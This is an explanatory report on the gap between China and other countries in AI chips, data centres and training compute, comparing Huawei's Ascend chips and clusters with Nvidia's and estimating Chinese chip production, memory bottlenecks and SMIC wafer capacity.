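# The gap between China and other countries in AI chips, data centres and training data

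## What AI chips, computing power and training data are

AI systems such as chatbots need enormous amounts of computing power, which specialised chips supply, and data, most of it text. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI development, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research organisation Epoch AI. China has the world's second-largest data centre capacity and plenty of electricity, but it makes only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, and since October 2022 US export controls have restricted which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Export controls are rules that require a government licence before anyone supplies listed goods or technology to certain countries or companies. Estimates of the resulting gap between the United States and China vary a good deal, often because they count different things.

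### Inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running it means multiplying the parameters by numbers that represent the input, then adding up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at once, while an AI chip does many thousands. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most AI chips. Its chips are called GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because they descend from hardware for drawing images. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does the Chinese electronics company Huawei, whose series is called Ascend.

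An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon full of fine copper wiring. Joining the pieces is called packaging. In a September 2026 report on Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI puts the largest possible logic die at roughly 850 square millimetres. Newer designs get round that limit by placing dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory in one package.

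Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres. A more advanced node fits more transistors into the same area. Yield is the share of manufactured dies or packages that work. Larger dies have lower yields because each has more area where a defect can occur.

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A shortage of any one part delays the whole package. Memory was probably the scarcest part in late 2025. Because a count of finished chips does not show which part is scarce, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic, packaging and memory separately.

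### How text becomes a model

Training data is the material a model learns from. For a language model, most of it is text, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Developers remove duplicates and low-quality text. A program then cuts the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number.

Training starts from random parameters. The model receives a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, works out which small changes to the parameters would make that token more likely, and applies them. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold a compressed record of patterns in the text, including grammar, facts and the conventions of working code.

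A later stage of training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, such as answers that people have written or ranked, and mathematics and programming exercises whose solutions a computer can check. Some of the data comes from other models, and training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run.

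The amount of text and the amount of arithmetic rise together. The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the rate per second. A standard approximation for language models is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction.

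### Why it takes thousands of chips

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the field's standard for comparison, is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If H100s ran at 40% of that speed in practice, one chip would need about 500 years to train the model, and 10,000 working together would need about 18 days.

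One chip would also run out of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (two bytes), and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory to hold corrections and intermediate results.

The computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). About 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, a third from longer training runs and the rest from better chips, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

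During training, the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model, so they need very fast links and usually sit in one building or campus. A data centre also needs network switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling and power equipment, according to Epoch AI. A leading AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws roughly twice the combined power rating of its chips. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling, and is measured in megawatts or gigawatts.

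Most of the computing power used in AI goes to work other than the final training run. Researchers first run large numbers of experiments to find out which designs and data work. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, spent more of its 2024 research and development compute budget on experiments and other research than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes computing power. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development and half for inference. A company with few chips may therefore manage one impressive training run but lack the capacity to try out ideas or serve customers.

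### Two ways to rate a chip

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them by the unit is nearly useless. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. In practice, one multiplies the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, where many entries are zero.

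The formula includes bit length because shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to process. Halving the length roughly doubles the speed, as Epoch AI explains, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out the gain. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast and its TPP stays the same. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a similar rated speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second, but these are 8-bit operations, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, about half that of the H100.

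Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same rated speed. Epoch AI calculates it as

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

and falls back on 16-bit speeds for chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI instead divides one TPP by another. For most chips the two methods agree. They part for chips with unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, such as Nvidia's B300, whose 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second give a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100s. Its lead at 8 bits is smaller.

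### What the ratings leave out

Both measures describe a chip's maximum rate of arithmetic, which chips rarely sustain because they are often waiting for data. A chip has to read every parameter of an ordinary model from memory to produce one token. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a guide to the export rules by the data centre contractor Introl. At that speed, reading the parameters takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators narrow the difference by serving many users with each pass through memory, but memory speed still limits much of inference. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic rating, so H100e doesn't reflect the improvement.

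In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security sets a ceiling on memory speed as well as on TPP, and asks exporters to state memory capacity and the speed of links between chips. Epoch AI has an index for inference that also accounts for memory and links. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while computing power alone grew 2.6-fold.

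Links between chips matter most in training, where tens of thousands of chips can stand idle while results travel between them. Software determines how well the work is divided among the chips and scheduled. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips fall further short of their rated performance than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature. Few companies publish their chips' utilisation, which is the share of rated capacity that does useful work.

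### Made, owned, located, used

Suppose TSMC makes 10,000 Nvidia chips in Taiwan. A Singaporean company buys them and installs them in Malaysia, and an AI company in Beijing rents them over the internet. The Beijing company can use all 10,000 chips, but they don't count towards Chinese production, the stock that Chinese companies own, or the stock located in China. Using chips in someone else's data centre like this is called remote access. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes roughly a fifth of China's computing power to remote access as of November 2026.

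The same caution applies to American figures. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e of computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but owned very little of it. Epoch AI's ownership figures attribute those chips to the cloud companies that rent them out.

Production is the amount made in a year, while the stock is what has accumulated over the years, less what owners have scrapped. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If growth holds steady at that rate, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the computing power ever produced, so a country that misses a single year of supply falls far behind.

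Whether a chip counts as Chinese can depend on whether one goes by its designer or the makers of its parts. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, but a teardown showed that it contained logic dies from the Taiwanese company TSMC and memory from South Korea.

### How outsiders count chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue the company reports each quarter. It divides that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is good agreement for an outside estimate. Sales figures overstate the number of chips in use, however, because a delivered chip can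 take months to begin running in a data centre.

Customs records help show where chips end up. The exporting and importing countries each record the same trade, so their figures can be checked against each other. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling.

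Satellite images of individual sites show buildings and cooling equipment, which indicate how much power a site can use and so roughly how many chips it can hold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) combines such images with Amazon's own statements to estimate that there are about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips on two American campuses.

All of these methods work less well for China. Huawei makes no disclosure comparable to Nvidia's, so You and colleagues had to reconcile outside analysts' estimates. For Ascend production in 2025, these ranged from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The low figure may cover only chips made wholly within China. Smuggling also goes unreported, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through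 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

Earlier in 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power that Chinese companies use, including capacity rented abroad. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access, and reaches about 2.7 million H100e. In a companion piece, a colleague estimated how many chips are needed to support the companies' chatbots, recommendation systems and training runs, and reached 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate takes a minimum need of about 558,000 H100e and assumes that a fifth of all the chips are in use at any moment. The colleague considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible,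 which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

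## How Chinese AI chips and clusters perform against Nvidia's

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 but reads its memory slightly faster. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while much of inference (running a trained model) depends on memory speed, so Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in inference than in training. Among Chinese AI chip designers, which include Cambricon, Huawei has the largest share of the Chinese market, and most published comparisons concern its chips.

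### Chip against chip

Most of the specifications below come from *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Tom's Hardware) and *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Speeds are in trillions of operations per second and exclude the higher ratings for sparse data. A dash in the price column means there is no estimate.

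| Chip (year) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2024) | 752 at 16 bits | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about $26,000 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | $16,000–20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | $44,000 at launch |
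| Nvidia H200 (2023) | 1,979 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | – |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 5,000 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about $40,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19–22 TB/s | – |

The prices are rough. The 910C price is calculated from Blablová and Rahman's estimate of the chip's speed per dollar. Epoch AI assumes $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) values a reported order for 160,000 950DTs from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek at $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each.

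The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory, because Huawei built them for different stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can use each parameter it reads from memory in many calculations, and prefill needs fast arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time. For each token it reads the parameters again, along with stored results from the conversation so far (the KV cache), so it needs high memory bandwidth. Huawei gave the 950PR cheap, slower memory for prefill, which leaves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT to use in decode.

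The older 910C scores higher than the 950 on total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, at about 12,000 (752 × 16) against 8,000. Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 each in the 950. Epoch AI thinks it did this to improve yield, because the 950 relies much more than the 910C on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

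### Why bandwidth is easier to match than arithmetic

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit precision and 5 times as fast at 8-bit. Part of the 4-bit gap comes from silicon area, since Nvidia's two logic dies cover roughly twice as much as Huawei's. The remaining factor of about three comes from denser transistors and differences in clock speed, power and circuit design.

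A chip's memory bandwidth depends on its memory stacks. Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks and reads 8 terabytes a second, while Huawei's 950DT has four and reads 4, so each stack delivers about 1 terabyte a second in both chips. If the 950DT costs half as much as the B300, as Epoch AI assumes, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

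The 950DT and the B300 may no longer be tied on bandwidth per dollar. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, the chip now costs $32,000 and the B300 offers 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. But Chinese companies can't easily switch to the B300, because Nvidia doesn't sell it directly in China.

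### Density, area and layers

The number of transistors in a package is roughly

transistors = transistors per mm² × area of each die × number of dies × layers

so a company that leads in several of these factors multiplies its advantages.

Density depends on lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC has to use deep-ultraviolet machines, whose 193-nanometre light cannot print the finest lines in a single exposure. It prints those layers in several precisely aligned exposures, which slows production and creates more chances for error.

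SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser and Chinese extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to arrive after 2030, which would keep SMIC at 5 to 7 nm-class nodes for the rest of the decade. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028, so it would still fit about twice as many transistors into the same area.

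Larger dies could make up for some of this, but yield falls roughly exponentially with area. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would give a yield of about 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, 18% for 665 and 12% for 800.

Joining more dies in one package avoids that problem, but one failed connection can ruin everything in the package. Huawei's roadmap relies on this approach. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at 8-bit calculations. If the new process adds only 20%, the remaining threefold gain must come from larger dies, more dies per package and better design. TSMC is enlarging its packages too, from 5.5 times the maximum die area in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

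The last factor is the number of layers of logic in a chip. Nvidia's Feynman, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack two. On TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, that would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, against 137 million for an Ascend chip of the same year. Stacking alone would widen Nvidia's density lead from twofold to nearly fourfold.

Huawei is ahead of its own schedule but still far behind Nvidia. In September 2026 it brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. That chip should read memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, faster than Nvidia's B300, but its 8-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second only matches that of the older H100. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, has a planned 4-bit speed of 28,000 trillion operations per second, below that of Nvidia's Rubin.

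### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes to get round the limit on density by stacking logic circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It divides a block of circuitry between two dies and joins them by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to pads on the other. This allows far more connections than solder does. The transistors stay the same size, but up to twice as many fit in the same footprint. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the die on a long wire.

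Huawei's 2026 Kirin phone chip partly uses LogicFolding. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but it measured those two gains in different settings, and the chip can't deliver both at once.

A phone chip is a fairly easy test of stacking because it draws perhaps 10 watts, against hundreds for an AI chip, and heat is harder to remove from a stack. Larger dies would also lower the yield. At the defect rate assumed above, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would, before counting bonding failures.

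Huawei therefore plans several more generations of phone chips before the first folded Ascend, the 990, in 2030. By 2031 it wants two stacked 5 nm-class dies to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. Epoch AI still expects the stacked chip to be worse in power efficiency, yield and cost than a true 1.4 nm chip. The plan is nonetheless a serious one, because most of the equipment for bonding two layers is outside the export controls and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products.

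### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

For now, Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. CloudMatrix 384, its 2025 system, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 chips each and four hold switches. The network is non-blocking, so all the chips can send data at their full speed of 400 gigabytes a second at the same time. Nvidia's NVL72 has a non-blocking network for 72 chips in one rack, at 900 gigabytes a second each. Data leaving that rack travels at only a ninth of that speed, so Nvidia's software is designed to keep the heaviest traffic inside.

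Copper cables work within a rack, but the longer links in CloudMatrix need optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 of them, or 18 per chip. They also calculate that CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and 2.5 times as much per unit of arithmetic. Optical parts also fail, and Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with a similar network in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

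The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can hold up to 8,192 chips, too many for a non-blocking network. Huawei instead connects them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joining eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip must pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei says each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into the network, but data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the total traffic that can cross between the two halves of the system, a standard test of such networks.

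The system Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei says SuperPoDs in this family are in large-scale commercial use but has not said how large they are.

These clusters suit mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An operator can spread the experts across many chips, so that each chip holds and reads fewer parameters. The chips then exchange many very small messages, for which how quickly a link can start sending matters more than how much data it can carry per second. A SuperPoD is much less suited to work that repeatedly moves large amounts of data between distant chips, as large training runs often do.

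### Do systems matter more than chips?

Patel and colleagues think Huawei is a generation behind Nvidia in chips and arguably a generation ahead in systems. They argue that customers need a working cluster, whatever it is made of. Huawei's CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72. Each chip is about a third as fast, but the whole system has nearly twice the computing power, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory. It is less energy-efficient, but China has plenty of electricity. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argued in 2026 that packaging, optical networks and joint design of hardware and software were narrowing the effective gap.

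Huawei needs far more chips than Nvidia to reach the same computing speed, and it has too few to meet even Chinese demand. A full SuperPoD of 8,192 950DTs can do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 1,640 B300s, or 23 racks of 72. Seven racks of Rubin chips would match it. Good networking keeps chips busy, but it can't raise their combined rated speed. Nvidia could also link thousands of chips in several levels, but it has less reason to accept the extra switches, failures and uneven speeds because 72 of its chips can handle so much of the work.

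The same SuperPoD has the memory bandwidth of about 4,100 B300s, or 57 racks, which gives more support to the argument that systems can make up for weak chips. If they can, it is most likely in decode, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

### CANN and CUDA

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed a developer gets. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools refined for well over fifteen years. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is more than a decade younger. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported complaints that CANN crashed often and was poorly documented, and Huawei was sending engineers to large customers to help them move their code.

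CANN has improved a lot since then, at least for inference. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, CANN and CUDA were the only two systems that ran it well on the first day, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A year earlier, only CUDA had run DeepSeek's models well on release day. On AMD's chips, V4 at first produced one or two tokens a second per user, but AMD's engineers increased throughput more than a hundredfold in under a month. First-day measurements can therefore greatly understate what a chip can do.

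On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its own programming tools. In October *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) called Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", whereas Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel based their judgement largely on DeepSeek's models and on tools that DeepSeek's engineers had written. A company training a different model can't count on the same help. DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future chip designs, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

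### Training on Ascend

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That attempt came before the Ascend 950 series, so it is weak evidence about the newest chips.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since reported a success. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was feasible. Each token uses only about 48 billion of the parameters, and Meituan trained on some 35 trillion tokens, so the run needed

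6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. This rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests that Meituan used the older 910B or a similar chip. Cunningham assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and allowed for time lost to failures. On those assumptions, the training would have taken about 33 days.

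Meituan's account is therefore consistent. The company also says it never had to return to an earlier saved state, which would be impressive on a cluster of this size. But it has not disclosed how long the run took, how often chips failed or what share of their maximum speed they reached. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. The run is good evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model, but it doesn't show what the training cost.

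In Cunningham's own model, Nvidia's GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as a 950DT in training, although it is only about five times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The rest of the training gap comes from lower utilisation, communication delays and restarts after failures. Cunningham takes Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as an example and assumes that it trained on as much text as LongCat. The final training run alone would take about 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146, and perhaps five days on 50,000 GB300s.

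The stages after the main training run are easier to move to Chinese chips, because much of the work is generating answers with the model and scoring them, which resembles inference. The Shenzhen government says a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model at this later stage (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Reuters reported that Ascend chips did part of DeepSeek V4's training, but Huawei has not said which part.

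In September 2026 DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times. Huawei expects many of them to start training on its 950DT chip in 2027. The 950DT training clusters were still being tested in early December, and volume deliveries were due around the turn of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

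### Serving users on Ascend

The best evidence on inference comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the 950DT, with measurements from a busy afternoon of real use. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives the Ascend figures. DeepSeek compared them with those of an unnamed competitor, which the industry takes to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the prefill and decode rates for both chips.

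| Measurement | Ascend 950DT | Competitor | Ascend as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Output speed for one user, tokens/s | 138 | 239 | 58% |
| Prefill per chip, tokens/s | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode per chip, tokens/s | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Revenue per chip-hour at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

A 950DT has about 22% of a B200's rated 8-bit arithmetic and half its memory bandwidth. Its decode speed is 42% of the B200's, close to the bandwidth ratio, as expected. Its prefill speed is higher relative to the B200's than the arithmetic ratio would suggest. This goes against Epoch AI's expectation that Ascends fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's chips do, at least for code that DeepSeek has tuned this carefully.

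DeepSeek's results also lend some support to the systems argument. It runs the model on groups of 128 linked chips. Without changing the hardware, it raised decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second per chip by improving its code and spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

However, the workload favoured the Ascend. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but 97.2% of those were already in the cache, so the chips processed only about 2,800 new tokens per prompt. Prompts with more new text would require more prefill, where the Ascend is weakest. DeepSeek also designed V4 partly with Ascend inference in mind. The gap seems to widen as a chip serves more users. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a contributed article in 钛媒体, puts it at 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256.

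DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei's technology was about two years behind, while Epoch AI puts the current chip four years behind. The gap is smaller in inference than in arithmetic. The 950DT slightly beats Nvidia's H200 of late 2023 in inference, according to one Chinese comparison with published tests, but it has yet to match the H100 of 2022 in arithmetic.

Whether the Ascend is the cheaper way to serve users depends on costs that DeepSeek has not disclosed, as Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out. If a 950DT costs half as much as its rival and earns 37% as much, it earns about three-quarters as much per dollar spent on chips. At the raised price of $32,000, the figure is less than half. Deutsche Bank nevertheless estimates that DeepSeek's gross margin on the 950DT is about 80%, according to 世界新聞網's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. The bank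 treats this as an upper limit for other companies, because DeepSeek probably pays Huawei less than they do. It still considers leading foreign chips necessary for large-scale pre-training.

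## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. SMIC could probably supply logic dies for more chips than Huawei is making. The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies have only just begun to produce in quantity.

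These figures count chips made, and they credit each chip to the company that designed it, wherever its parts came from.

### Who makes AI chips outside China

American AI chips depend on companies in at least five countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes the logic dies, mostly in Taiwan. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. The machines in these factories come largely from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron and DISCO in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States.

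The US needs its allies' help to restrict chipmaking equipment. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that US rules exempt Dutch and Japanese companies on the grounds that their governments have their own controls. Those governments have often matched new US controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese chipmakers have used the delays to order years' worth of machines.

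Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all the world's HBM but used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers. Most leading-edge wafers went into phones, PCs and other products, so the four companies could get more by outbidding other customers. They can't get much more HBM this way, because almost all of it already goes into AI chips. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

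### SMIC's wafers

Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC makes most of the logic dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are starting to make HBM. China is relatively strong in packaging because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for the world's chipmakers for decades. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the package, and that a comparable chip at TSMC takes about three.

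Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ more than twofold. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources of the newspaper Nikkei who put all of China's 7 and 5 nm output below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for all processes at 22 nm and below. Because that range includes older processes, 45,000 at 7 nm and below looks high.

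Even the low estimate covers what Huawei needs this year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's, or 80 the size of the older 910C's. At SMIC's likely defect rate, about 49 of the 950 dies (35%) or 14 of the 910C dies (18%) on each wafer would work. Each chip uses two dies, so Huawei's 1.5 million chips would take roughly 9,000 wafers a month, or 11,000 if a fifth of the finished packages fail.

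A fragment of a Morgan Stanley report, which Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took from social media, suggests production on a similar scale. It puts SMIC's output at 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips, with yields reaching 30% by the end of the year. At that yield, this output would provide enough dies for about a million 910Cs a year.

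Huawei has to share SMIC's production lines, though. Phone chips also need them, and are better business for SMIC because small dies have higher yields. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. They don't compare manufacturing with memory, so their argument is compatible with a memory shortage. Small designers without Huawei's standing may well find it harder to get capacity at SMIC than to get memory.

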